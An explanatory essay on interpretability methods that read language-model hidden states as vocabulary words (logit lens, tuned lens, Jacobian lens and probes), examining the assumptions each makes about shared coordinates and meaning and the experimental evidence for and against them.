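# Does reading a language model's hidden states as words assume that they share the words' meaning?

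## What a vocabulary readout does and what it takes for granted

Given the opening of a passage, a large language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. In doing so, it produces many intermediate results, each a long list of numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. In one family of methods, a researcher takes a list of numbers from the middle of the computation, treats it as if it were the finished result, and reads off the words that the model would then produce. Researchers call such a method a lens, though "vocabulary readout" is more descriptive. The question here is what must be true for those words to correctly describe the model's internal states.

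### From tokens to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer ones take several. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model has a table with one vector for each token, and it begins by looking up the vectors for its input tokens. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

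The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings information to a position from earlier positions in the text, never from later ones. The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step from layer $\ell-1$ to layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out the normalisation inside the layers:

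$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector $h_\ell$ at one token position is the hidden state, or activation, after layer $\ell$. Every layer adds to a running vector called the residual stream. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compare it to a shared memory. The hidden state $h_\ell$ is therefore the original token vector plus every update through layer $\ell$.

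After the last layer, the model turns a vector into a prediction of the next token. It normalises the vector, which brings long and short vectors to a common scale, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score (its logit) is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The model does this at every position of the input, including those where the next token is already in the input.

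### The logit lens

The logit lens is that last step, taken early. For a hidden state $h$ from any layer,

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

The method applies the model's own normalisation, matrix and softmax to $h$, which comes from a layer where the model never applies them. It needs no training or data, and it shows what the model would predict if the computation stopped at that layer. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the method in 2020 and tested it on GPT-2. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) credit that work with leading to a body of research that projects a model's internal vectors into its vocabulary.

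A very small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the vectors have two entries, and leave normalisation out. The rows of $W_U$ are (1, 0) for *cat*, (0, 1) for *dog* and (−1, −1) for *car*. Somewhere in the middle of the model a hidden state is (2, 0). The scores are then

- *cat*: 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2
- *dog*: 0 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 0
- *car*: −1 × 2 − 1 × 0 = −2

The powers of $e$ are about 7.39, 1 and 0.14, which add up to 8.52, so the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the lens returns *cat*. (Dividing the state by the root mean square of its entries, a common form of normalisation, would shrink it to about (1.41, 0) and lower the probability of *cat* to 0.77, but the order would stay the same.) Almost any pair of numbers, even one drawn at random, would give one of the three tokens the highest probability, because the probabilities have to add up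 to one over those tokens.

One way of reading these scores takes almost nothing for granted. Since layers only ever add, the final state $h_L$ is the middle state plus whatever the later layers contribute, and so, normalisation aside,

$$W_U h_L = W_U h_\ell + W_U (h_L - h_\ell)$$

A lens score is the part of the final score already in place at layer $\ell$. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers use the same linearity in direct logit attribution, which credits each layer with its share of the final score. In the small example, if the later layers add (−3, 1), the final state is (−1, 1), the scores are −1, 1 and 0, and the model predicts *dog*. The earlier reading of *cat* gave the correct partial score of 2, but it was a poor forecast because the later layers subtracted 3. The sum does not establish what the state was about.

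Most people who use a lens want to know what the hidden state was about. In another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the logit lens the most prominent technique of its kind and write that its top tokens let researchers "directly interpret the semantic content" of an internal vector. In *LensLapse*, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) built a browser tool for these readouts and ran it on Pythia-70M, a small open six-layer model, with the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". At the last word, the fully trained model's top tokens from the lowest layer to the highest are *such*, *producing*, *business*, *capital*, *Tokyo* and *Tokyo*. The probability of *Tokyo* at the top layer is only 0.082, but the list of top tokens doesn't show this, and it is tempting to read the list as a mind arriving at an answer.

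By late 2026 the method is in common use, and Okada and colleagues call it standard. Zhang and colleagues list applications beyond the residual stream. Researchers have projected the outputs of single attention heads and found some that promote the right name in a sentence and others that suppress it. They have also projected the output weights of single neurons and found some that promote clusters of words such as "press", "news" and "media". *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies the lens to the image tokens of LLaVA, a model that takes pictures as well as text, to see which words rank highest for patches inside a plate, a hat or a bowl. Lincroft and colleagues teach the method to people with no background in machine learning. It now has enough variants that mischief wrote a guide to them, *the logit lens zoo* (2026). The two best known are the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each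 layer, and the Jacobian lens, which scores a word by the state's average effect on whether the model outputs it.

### How a probe differs

An older way of asking what a hidden state contains is to train a probe. The researcher first picks a property, say whether the text so far is about an animal, then collects hidden states from many passages and labels each one yes or no. A probe is a classifier fitted to those labelled examples. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum,

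$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h + b_{\text{probe}})$$

where fitting sets the weights and $g$ turns the sum into a prediction. In the two-entry example, the weights (1, 1) would do for "animal": the state (2, 0) scores 2, and a state pointing the way of *car* scores below zero.

The formula resembles the logit lens, since both take dot products with a hidden state, but the directions come from different places. With a probe, the researcher chooses a property and supplies the labels, and fitting finds a direction in whatever layer the examples came from. The lens uses the rows of $W_U$, which training shaped for predicting the next token at the last layer. It can therefore turn up a word that no one thought to look for, whereas a probe tests only for the chosen property. But a probe can detect a property that has no token, such as "animal" in the example, which the lens cannot do. Barez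 and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes only that the information is recoverable from the state, not that the model uses it. The same limit applies to the lens.

### Four assumptions

Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers and wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked *steward* highly before the last one ranked *co* first, presumably as the start of "copilot". The student was unsure what could follow from this result, and rightly so, because concluding that the model passed through a stereotype on its way to a neutral answer requires four separate assumptions.

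The first assumption, the coordinate assumption, is that the middle layer and the output layer use the same directions for the same things. Gurnee and colleagues state that the logit lens makes this assumption, and Zhang and colleagues list it as the method's main limitation. Suppose an early layer represents cats along the axis that the output layer uses for dogs. A state about a cat is then (0, 2), and the lens prints *dog*. This can happen even if the vocabulary has a word for the content, that word would describe it aptly, and the later layers use the content correctly. The student's *steward* could be a similar accident, in which a row of $W_U$ happens to lie close to a vector with a different function. One reason to suspect this is that *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) refers to the lens's "well-documented failure at middle layers". If the coordinates are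 wrong, the readout isn't evidence about the other three assumptions either, so each of those is best stated for a readout taken in the right coordinates.

The meaning assumption is that a high-scoring word indicates what the state is about. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the lens on Qwen3.5-2B, an open model from Alibaba, with the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The token *bug* scored 20.37 points above *insect*. Here the coordinates can be right, the vocabulary has other words for both senses, and the model may well act on the software sense. But *bug* has a single row in $W_U$ for all its senses, so a reader who saw only that word could think the state was about insects.

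A harder problem than ambiguous words is that $W_U$ scores tokens as candidates to come next, and the token a model is about to output can differ from what its hidden state represents. When the readout at layer 4 of Pythia-70M gives *capital* for the sentence about Japan, Okada and colleagues count it as a plausible but incorrect guess at the next word. It could as easily be a correct record of the sentence's topic, and the score would be the same. Similarly, *steward* may rank highly after "pilot" because stewards work on aircraft, rather than because of gender.

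The coverage assumption is that whatever a state carries has a name in the vocabulary. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", the response of plants to the length of the day, which a model may split into several fragments. If a state carries both *plant* and photoperiodism, the lens prints *plant*. That reading is correct, in the right coordinates, and names something the model uses, but photoperiodism has no row of its own in the vocabulary and so no entry in the list. English does have a word for photoperiodism, but the same survey defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural description in human terms. A longer vocabulary would not help with concepts that lack such a description. In the student's prompt, the content that matters most may be the relation between the two halves of each pair, and it is far from obvious which token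 would stand for that relation.

The last assumption, the use assumption, is that the model's later computation relies on what the readout shows. A state may carry *cat* in the right coordinates, as its actual subject and under its proper name, without any later layer using it. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), which studies models that read images, also distinguishes between reading a concept from a state and establishing that the model uses it. So *steward* could be a good reading of layers that had no part in producing *co*.

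No readout can settle this last point alone, because it concerns what the model does after computing the state. The usual test is to change the state and see whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one that reads "The Colosseum is in the city of". They took the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" and put it into the second prompt's run at the same layer. The prediction changed from *Rome* to *Paris*, which is good evidence that the state carries something the model can use to name a city. The lens ranked *France* first and *Paris* third for the same state.

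## Do middle layers use the output layer's coordinates?

In the three-token example, if a layer stores cats along the output layer's *dog* axis, the lens prints *dog*. Turning the state by 90 degrees, from (2, 0) to (0, 2), gives *dog* the same probability of about 0.87 that *cat* had before. Another quarter turn, to (−2, 0), makes the lens print *car*, again at about 0.87. Because the lens is equally confident in all three cases, nothing in its output reveals the error.

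A mismatch can also look like noise. Rotating (2, 0) by 45 degrees makes *cat* and *dog* tie at just under one half each. Real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a random rotation would leave the state almost perpendicular to every row of $W_U$. With 768 entries, its cosine with any given row would typically be about 0.04. Some token would still rank first, but mostly by luck, and the reader would see a list of unrelated words. This failure is safer because the reader notices it, whereas a sensible word can top the list even when the coordinates are wrong.

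### Which rotations matter

A common explanation for the lens's failures is that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the design singles out one set of axes. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, a study of the geometry of small transformers, credits the point to Elhage and colleagues. The argument runs as follows. Pick any rotation $Q$ and replace every hidden state $h$ with $Qh$. Rotate the input token vectors in the same way. Adjust every weight matrix that reads from the stream so that it first undoes $Q$, and every matrix that writes to the stream so that it applies $Q$ last. The unembedding matrix reads from the stream too, so it becomes $W_U Q^\top$, where $Q^\top$ is the reverse rotation. The scores are then

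$$(W_U Q^\top)(Q h) = W_U h$$

Rotating the whole model changes almost every number inside it, but not its behaviour or its lens readouts. (The normalisation step multiplies each entry by its own learned scale, which does single out axes, but one can fold those scales into the neighbouring weights first.) The lens depends only on the angles between the hidden states and the rows of $W_U$, and rotating both together preserves those angles. So the freedom to rotate the whole model cannot be what makes the lens wrong.

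Now suppose we rotate only the middle layers, so that layers 5 to 8 work on $Rh$ instead of $h$, with their weights adjusted to match, while the other layers and $W_U$ stay the same. The model's behaviour is again unchanged, but within those layers the lens now computes $W_U R h$, and its reading changes from *cat* to *dog*. Two models can therefore give the same output for every input while the lens shows different words, so testing their outputs cannot settle which reading to believe.

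Such a model pays for the difference, however. Layers only add, so some layer has to turn $h$ into $Rh$ by adding

$$Rh - h = (R - I)h$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For (2, 0) and a quarter turn, this update is (−2, 2), which is longer than the state itself. A later layer must add (2, −2) to bring the state back. In general, turning part of a state through an angle $\theta$ takes an update $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times as long as that part. The layers have to make these updates at every position of every text, and the predictions are no better for it.

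Oskin built a fixed 90-degree rotation into the middle of 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, so the models did not have to learn one. He trained them from scratch, with an added penalty that kept the first half of each network away from the output directions. Excluding two runs that failed, twenty-five runs with thirteen different rotations reached about the same quality as ordinary models. At that size, how the middle layers are oriented relative to the output seems to make little difference to how well a model trains.

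The orientation looks just as arbitrary when nobody inserts anything. Oskin took two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, lined them up by their output directions, and compared the directions their hidden states used for the same concepts. These were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for a random orientation and about 20 degrees when he compared a model with itself. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so an angle near 90 degrees means the directions are unrelated. Within one model, the concept directions also turn by about 29 degrees from each layer to the next. By the formula above, a turn of that size takes an update about half as long as the part of the state that turns, so these models do make the updates that changing coordinates requires.

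### Reasons for and against alignment

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that the residual stream has no preferred rotation before training. Any alignment between the middle layers and $W_U$ must therefore come from training.

Residual connections are one reason to expect middle layers to use the output layer's coordinates. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there, in the same coordinates, unless a later layer cancels it. A layer that already has evidence for *Tokyo* can therefore contribute to that token's final logit by adding a vector along its row of $W_U$. Zhang and colleagues say this additive structure makes the logit lens possible. But later layers cancel much of what earlier layers add. In a follow-up, *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how much of a vector's direction survives to the output. A vector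 added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, and one added in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths.

The second reason applies only to models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, which use the same table to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. According to *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023), this was the original rationale for the logit lens: if the stream starts and ends in the same coordinates, it plausibly keeps them in between. But it doesn't have to, and Oskin found that the bottom two layers of a model with tied embeddings move the input token off its own direction. In a model with separate tables, the stream may not even start and end in the same coordinates. *VASAE* (2026) suggests that the input table supplies word directions near the input, while the output table may suit later layers better.

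Katz and Belinkov also found a change of coordinates inside a tied model. Each attention head in GPT-2 computes a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions, and an output matrix then maps the result into the residual stream. On 100 factual prompts, they applied the lens to the heads' results before and after this matrix, and compared the top 50 tokens with the top 50 for the output of the whole attention block. The lens returned words in both cases, but the tokens from before the matrix showed no relation to the block's. Applying the matrix produced an overlap that grew with depth until it dropped in the final layers.

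Neither reason explains why a concept that the model is *not* about to output should lie along an output direction. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, discusses this in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up *basketball* at the token "Jordan", along with other facts such as *Chicago*, even though *basketball* is a poor guess for the word after "Jordan". The middle layers could have represented *basketball* in a way unrelated to the output, and Nanda finds it surprising that applying $W_U$ to their hidden states works even somewhat.

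The first of Nanda's two suggestions is that the model may use one direction for the concept of basketball both in the Jordan prompt and in contexts where it says "basketball" next, because it is efficient for many parts of the model to read the same direction. That shared direction would have to lie at least partly along the output row for "basketball".

The other suggestion is about how the parts of the model that write a concept and those that read it come to use the same direction. Any direction would work, as long as they share it across many prompts. Training on any one prompt strengthens a somewhat arbitrary direction. If each of these directions points even slightly towards the concept's output row, that shared component adds up over many prompts while the rest cancels out. After enough training, the concept lies near its output row because that was the only direction all the prompts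 had in common.

Both are guesses, as Nanda says. If they are right, two models aligned by their output directions should roughly agree on where their concepts lie, but Oskin's pair did not agree at all. Size may explain the conflict. Nanda's evidence comes from a frontier model and from Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, while Oskin's models are about two hundred times smaller than the Qwen model. The obvious test would be to compare models of the larger size trained from different seeds. Nanda also limits the argument to concepts that many parts of the model use. If only one part writes a concept and only one other part reads it, the two can use a private direction.

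Keeping the middle layers away from the output directions also has an advantage. Attention averages vectors from many positions, and if those vectors were word predictions, averaging would blur them together. Oskin tested this by rotating the vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions before attention averaged them. This did 64 times as much damage to the model's predictions as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, with no averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05. This is strong evidence that averaging causes the extra damage, at least for small rotations. At 40 degrees the ratio was only 16, because so large a rotation is harmful in any direction. It is less clear that averaging explains why the middle layers stay away from the output directions. The MLPs write just as far from those directions through most of the network, and they don't average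 over positions. Oskin's explanation is that the MLPs share a workspace with attention and so write where attention reads.

### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens has had similarly mixed results. In the original post, *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's intermediate distributions made intuitive sense. A note added in 2021 reports trials on other models, including GPT-Neo and CTRL, and a changed decoder that helped a great deal with some of them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this decoder, which runs the hidden state through the model's last layer before applying $W_U$, and reports that it was only partly successful.

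Their own tests covered several model families. On a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also worked poorly on BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the top token in more than half the layers was often the *input* token rather than a plausible next word. That reading could still be correct. In a model with tied embeddings, a state that still carries the vector of its input token would score highly for that token, and the lens would be using the right coordinates. But someone who took the word for a prediction would be misled, and someone moving from one model family to another would not know which kind of information to expect.

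Belrose and colleagues also measured a bias that appears only when many readouts are averaged. They averaged the probability the lens gave each vocabulary token across a large body of text, and did the same for the model's final output. If the lens were only uncertain in earlier layers, the two averages should agree. In GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits for most layers (measured as KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions). For comparison, the final outputs of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion differed by 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the successive readouts cannot be the beliefs of a rational agent updating on evidence, because someone could reliably win bets against the early layers.

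Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The first is a shifted origin. In the small example, the later layers added (−3, 1). If they added that same vector for every text, the model would come to rely on it, and a lens that left it out would be wrong by the same amount every time. The second cause is drift in the axes. The team compared how the entries of hidden states vary together at different layers of Pythia-12B, and found that the patterns became less alike the further apart the layers were. In many cases the last layer differed sharply from those before it.

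The problem persists in newer models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested interpretability methods on versions of OLMo, an open 16-layer model, that researchers had fine-tuned to have known quirks, such as an interest in Italian food or military submarines. At layer 7, the probability that the logit lens gave to words related to the quirk was almost always at or below the noise floor. The lens more often did substantially better in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues likewise call the logit lens's readouts in earlier layers uninterpretable. Their own Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers, but its readouts are also noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

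Noise can also mislead a researcher who takes it as evidence that nothing is there. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin tested whether what one component writes matches what a component in a later layer responds to. When he read the first through $W_U$ and the second in its own layer's coordinates, the correlation was −0.02, which looks like no connection. When he read both in the second component's coordinates, using that layer's average state for each token, the correlation was 0.28.

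Sometimes, though, the lens shows no answer in the middle layers because the model has not computed one yet. In the models studied in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, the final prediction ranked first in the readout from layer 9.2 of 12 onwards on average, and at 39% of positions it did so only at the last layer. Oskin tested whether the late layers were just rotating an existing answer towards $W_U$. The best-fitting rotation accounted for only 38% of the change across those layers, and most of the resulting state was new, so better coordinates would not have revealed much of that content earlier.

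His main measure is the angle between the lens scores of what a layer writes and the model's final scores, which is around 80 to 90 degrees for the middle layers. Such an angle shows that a layer's readout doesn't resemble the final prediction, but the readout could still be meaningful. For example, a middle layer that decoded correctly to *capital* on the way to an answer of *Tokyo* could get a similar angle. The comparison between seeds is better evidence that the coordinates are arbitrary, because it doesn't assume that the middle layers should already hold the answer.

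### Training a transformer to be readable

If the coordinates don't line up by themselves, one could train the model until they do. Oskin tried this by adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_t\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\text{softmax}(z_t)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z_t^{(\ell)})\right)\right]$$

Here $z_t$ are the model's final scores at position $t$, $z_t^{(\ell)}$ are the logit lens's scores at layer $\ell$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart their two distributions are. The penalty averages this over the $L$ layers and over positions, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Engineers have used similar training methods to let a model stop at an earlier layer and save computation.

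As $\alpha$ rose, the angle between the middle layers' readout and the final scores fell from 75 degrees to 15, as intended. But the models got steadily worse. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rose from 19 to 28. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 0.271 to 0.142.

A second penalty, on the angle alone, seemed to avoid this drawback. Six of fifteen runs produced usable models, compared with five of nine for ordinary training, and those six came close to normal quality, with a perplexity of 19.5. But their MLPs added an average of 9,103 to the correct token's score, compared with 255 in an ordinary model, and their attention layers subtracted an average of 8,113. Their early and middle layers also used about fourteen effective dimensions instead of twenty-five, and the change did not show up in any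 of the standard benchmarks.

Even if the model's quality stays normal, the penalty does little to help someone who wants to read the model. It trains each layer to match the final prediction, so a lens works in the right coordinates at nearly every layer but mostly prints the final answer each time. The steps that led to the answer are no easier to see.

Oskin's other attempts don't change the residual stream, but change the parts that read from it. In an ordinary MLP, each unit takes a weighted sum of the hidden state and passes it through a fixed curve, and the result has no predefined meaning. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) replaces the curve with operations on two values, $A$ and $B$. Each value is between 0 and 1 and represents the degree to which some feature is present. One kind of unit computes $A \times B$, which means "both A and B", and another computes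 $A \times (1 - B)$, which means "A but not B".

The same idea was harder to apply to attention. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, first tied each head's output to the token table so that it would decode into words. The heads stopped responding to the text and produced one constant output that matched how common each word is in general, which was the easiest way to improve the predictions. The design that worked limits what a head detects to values between 0 and 1 but doesn't restrict what it writes. In five variants, between 44% and 62% of these values became clear detectors of some feature of the context.

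*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* combines the two designs and adds a penalty on values near the middle of the range, to make the detectors decisive. By itself that penalty backfired. It averages $v(1-v)$ over a value $v$, and this equals

$$\mu(1-\mu) - \text{var}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of $v$ and var its variance. A detector that switches cleanly between 0 and 1 brings this to zero, but so does one stuck at 0 for every text. Most units got stuck, and only 2% of the MLP inputs remained decisive and responsive. A second penalty, on values that vary too little, fixed this, and letting each unit learn how far to use the new operations raised the share to 78% in the MLPs and 50% in attention. The paper reports quality on a par with a conventional model, from a single run at 125 million parameters. (The most legible version scored 0.232 on LAMBADA, a little below the 0.254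 to 0.271 of the ordinary models in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, though the evaluations may not be strictly comparable.)

What the units respond to became readable, but their outputs still go into the residual stream in whatever coordinates training settles on. The logit lens did no better there than usual. Its accuracy in the middle layers was 0.05 to 0.08, against 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear map for each layer, so part of the prediction was present in coordinates that $W_U$ doesn't decode. For example, given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model answers *worst*. The logit lens shows words related to that answer only from layer 9. With the learned maps, they appear from layer 3, and a unit in layer 5 decodes to *opposite*. $W_U$ decoded the outputs of only 38.7% of the MLP units into a nameable category. Also allowing each unit its own learned coordinates raised this to 65.3%,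 leaving about a third that couldn't be named either way.

These experiments support the view that hidden states are not readable through $W_U$ by default, at least in small models. They don't show that ordinary models are unreadable. According to the paper, a conventional transformer should have much the same structure, and many of its units can be labeled too. The models differ in how many units matter. To predict *than* after "The cat is much bigger", a conventional model relied on about 1,200 contributors, and the most readable version on about 15.

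Fixing the coordinates may also hurt performance much less than forcing the answer into every layer. In the last experiment in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin drew a set of axes at random before training and added a penalty that pushed the first six layers to organise their states along them. Seven of eight runs adopted these axes. Perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5, and benchmark scores stayed in the normal range. The axes had no words attached, so a reader would still have to find out what each one stood for, but would know in advance which directions to examine.

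## What the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens and probes each assume

People who want to read a model's states usually can't control how it was trained. They commonly leave the model unchanged and insert a separate matrix between each middle layer and $W_U$, to put the states in coordinates that $W_U$ can decode. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both do this, but they obtain their matrices differently, so the same state can give *red* under one and *Mars* under the other.

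### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues derive the tuned lens from what the logit lens leaves out. If layer $k$ adds the update $F_k$, the model's final scores are

$$W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big)$$

The logit lens replaces the whole sum with zero. A constant vector $b_\ell$, learned for each layer, is a better stand-in. It corrects the shifted origin but not the drift in the axes, so the tuned lens also multiplies the state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

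$$\text{tuned}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell))$$

A matrix plus a constant is an affine map. The model itself stays fixed, and training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final prediction at the same position:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\text{tuned}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\right]$$

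Each map starts as the identity, so the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens before training. Training a full set of maps takes less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

If the later layers in the small example add (−3, 1) to every state, training would arrive at $b = (-3, 1)$. For the state (2, 0), the tuned lens would then print *dog*, which the model goes on to predict, while the logit lens prints *cat*. The tuned lens predicts the model's output better, but it no longer shows that the state pointed towards *cat*.

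The tuned lens works well as a forecast. Belrose and colleagues found it less biased than the logit lens and much better at predicting text, including on BLOOM, where the logit lens had failed. To check whether it relies on the same features as the model, they identified the directions whose removal most changed the lens's readout, then removed those directions from the model's own states. At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. The lens therefore relies on features the model also uses, at least that late in the network.

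### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It starts from a different question: if the state changed slightly, how would the model's final states change, both at this position and at later ones? For a small change $\delta$ to the state at position $t$, the change at a position $t'$ is approximately

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

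The matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the final state changes with entry $j$ of the middle one. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use that this prompt makes of the concept. To isolate the general tendency, the team averages over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

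$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{passages},\ t \le t'}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

To read a state $h$ from layer $\ell$, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's own last step:

$$\text{J-lens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h))$$

Building the lens requires no labels and no training. It takes one backward pass through the model per passage for each dimension of the state, and ten passages were enough for the lens to outperform the other two in the team's tests. The matrices depend on the version of the model but not on the task, as *U-Space* (2026) notes, so the same set can be used for every later reading of that version.

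The logit lens is the case $J_\ell = I$. To see what that assumes, take one layer's step, $h_k = h_{k-1} + F_k(h_{k-1})$. Its derivative is $I + F'_k$, and along a single position the later layers together give

$$(I + F'_L)\cdots(I + F'_{\ell+1})$$

Barring a coincidence, this product equals $I$ only if every $F'_k$ is zero, meaning that no later layer changes its update in response to the state. The assumption is more reasonable when fewer layers remain. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses lenses to look for backdoors in fine-tuned models, points out that the two lenses coincide at the last layer.

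In the small example, the added vector (−3, 1) is the same for every state, so its derivative is zero and the J-lens prints *cat*. Suppose instead that a middle layer stores cats along the output layer's *dog* axis, as (0, 2), and later layers rotate the state back by 90 degrees. The Jacobian is then that rotation, which maps (0, 2) to (2, 0), so the J-lens again prints *cat*. The J-lens corrects any rotation that the model itself undoes before the output, so it does not assume that the layers share coordinates.

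The Jacobian lens does make other assumptions. A derivative describes a very small change, but the lens multiplies $J_\ell$ by the whole state. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the approximation becomes exact only as the change shrinks to zero, and that it fails at smaller changes where the later layers' response is strongly curved. Averaging also loses information. If a direction makes *cat* more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens doesn't show it.

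The average also weights later positions unequally. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. In some of these pairs, the two positions are the same or close together. The others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. A lens built from only the top 10% to 20% of positions recovered intermediate concepts significantly better. So "later" in "what the model may say now or later" often means the next few words.

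### A comparison on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. For example, a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun requires the intermediate *Mars* to reach the answer *red*. The sets cover two-step factual questions, prompts in other languages, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, arithmetic with several operations, the first lines of rhyming couplets, and misspelled words.

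The team counted an intermediate as recovered if it was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. They combined the results for many values of $k$ into one score, which is 1 if the intermediate always ranks first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and evoked concepts, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing for evoked concepts and couplets, where the next token is a full stop or a line break.

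Counting a hit at any layer is a lenient standard. At $k = 10$, a lens that ranks *Mars* tenth at one layer, among unrelated words, gets the same credit as a lens that shows it at twenty layers. The team usually reports 25 layers, and ten tokens from each make up to 250 words. The main problem is that a reader who did not already know the intermediate would have to pick it out from up to 249 others. Luck is a smaller concern, since 250 random draws from a vocabulary of 100,000 would include a given word only about once in 400 tries.

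In a second test, the team removed each lens's direction for the intermediate from the hidden states and measured how much the model's output changed. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. J-lens directions come from derivatives of the output, but those derivatives describe how a state affects the model's saying *Mars*, averaged over unrelated text. The test measures the effect on a prediction of *red*, so the way the directions are computed doesn't guarantee the result. In all three sizes of Claude, swapping one intermediate for another also changed the answer more often along J-lens directions than along the other lenses' directions.

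The ranking reverses when the measure is agreement with the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens is worst, and through most of the network it is further from the model's prediction than the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, which is fair given what the J-lens is for. But it means researchers can't validate a J-lens readout by comparing it with the model's next token. They have to use prompts whose intermediate step is already known, or interventions.

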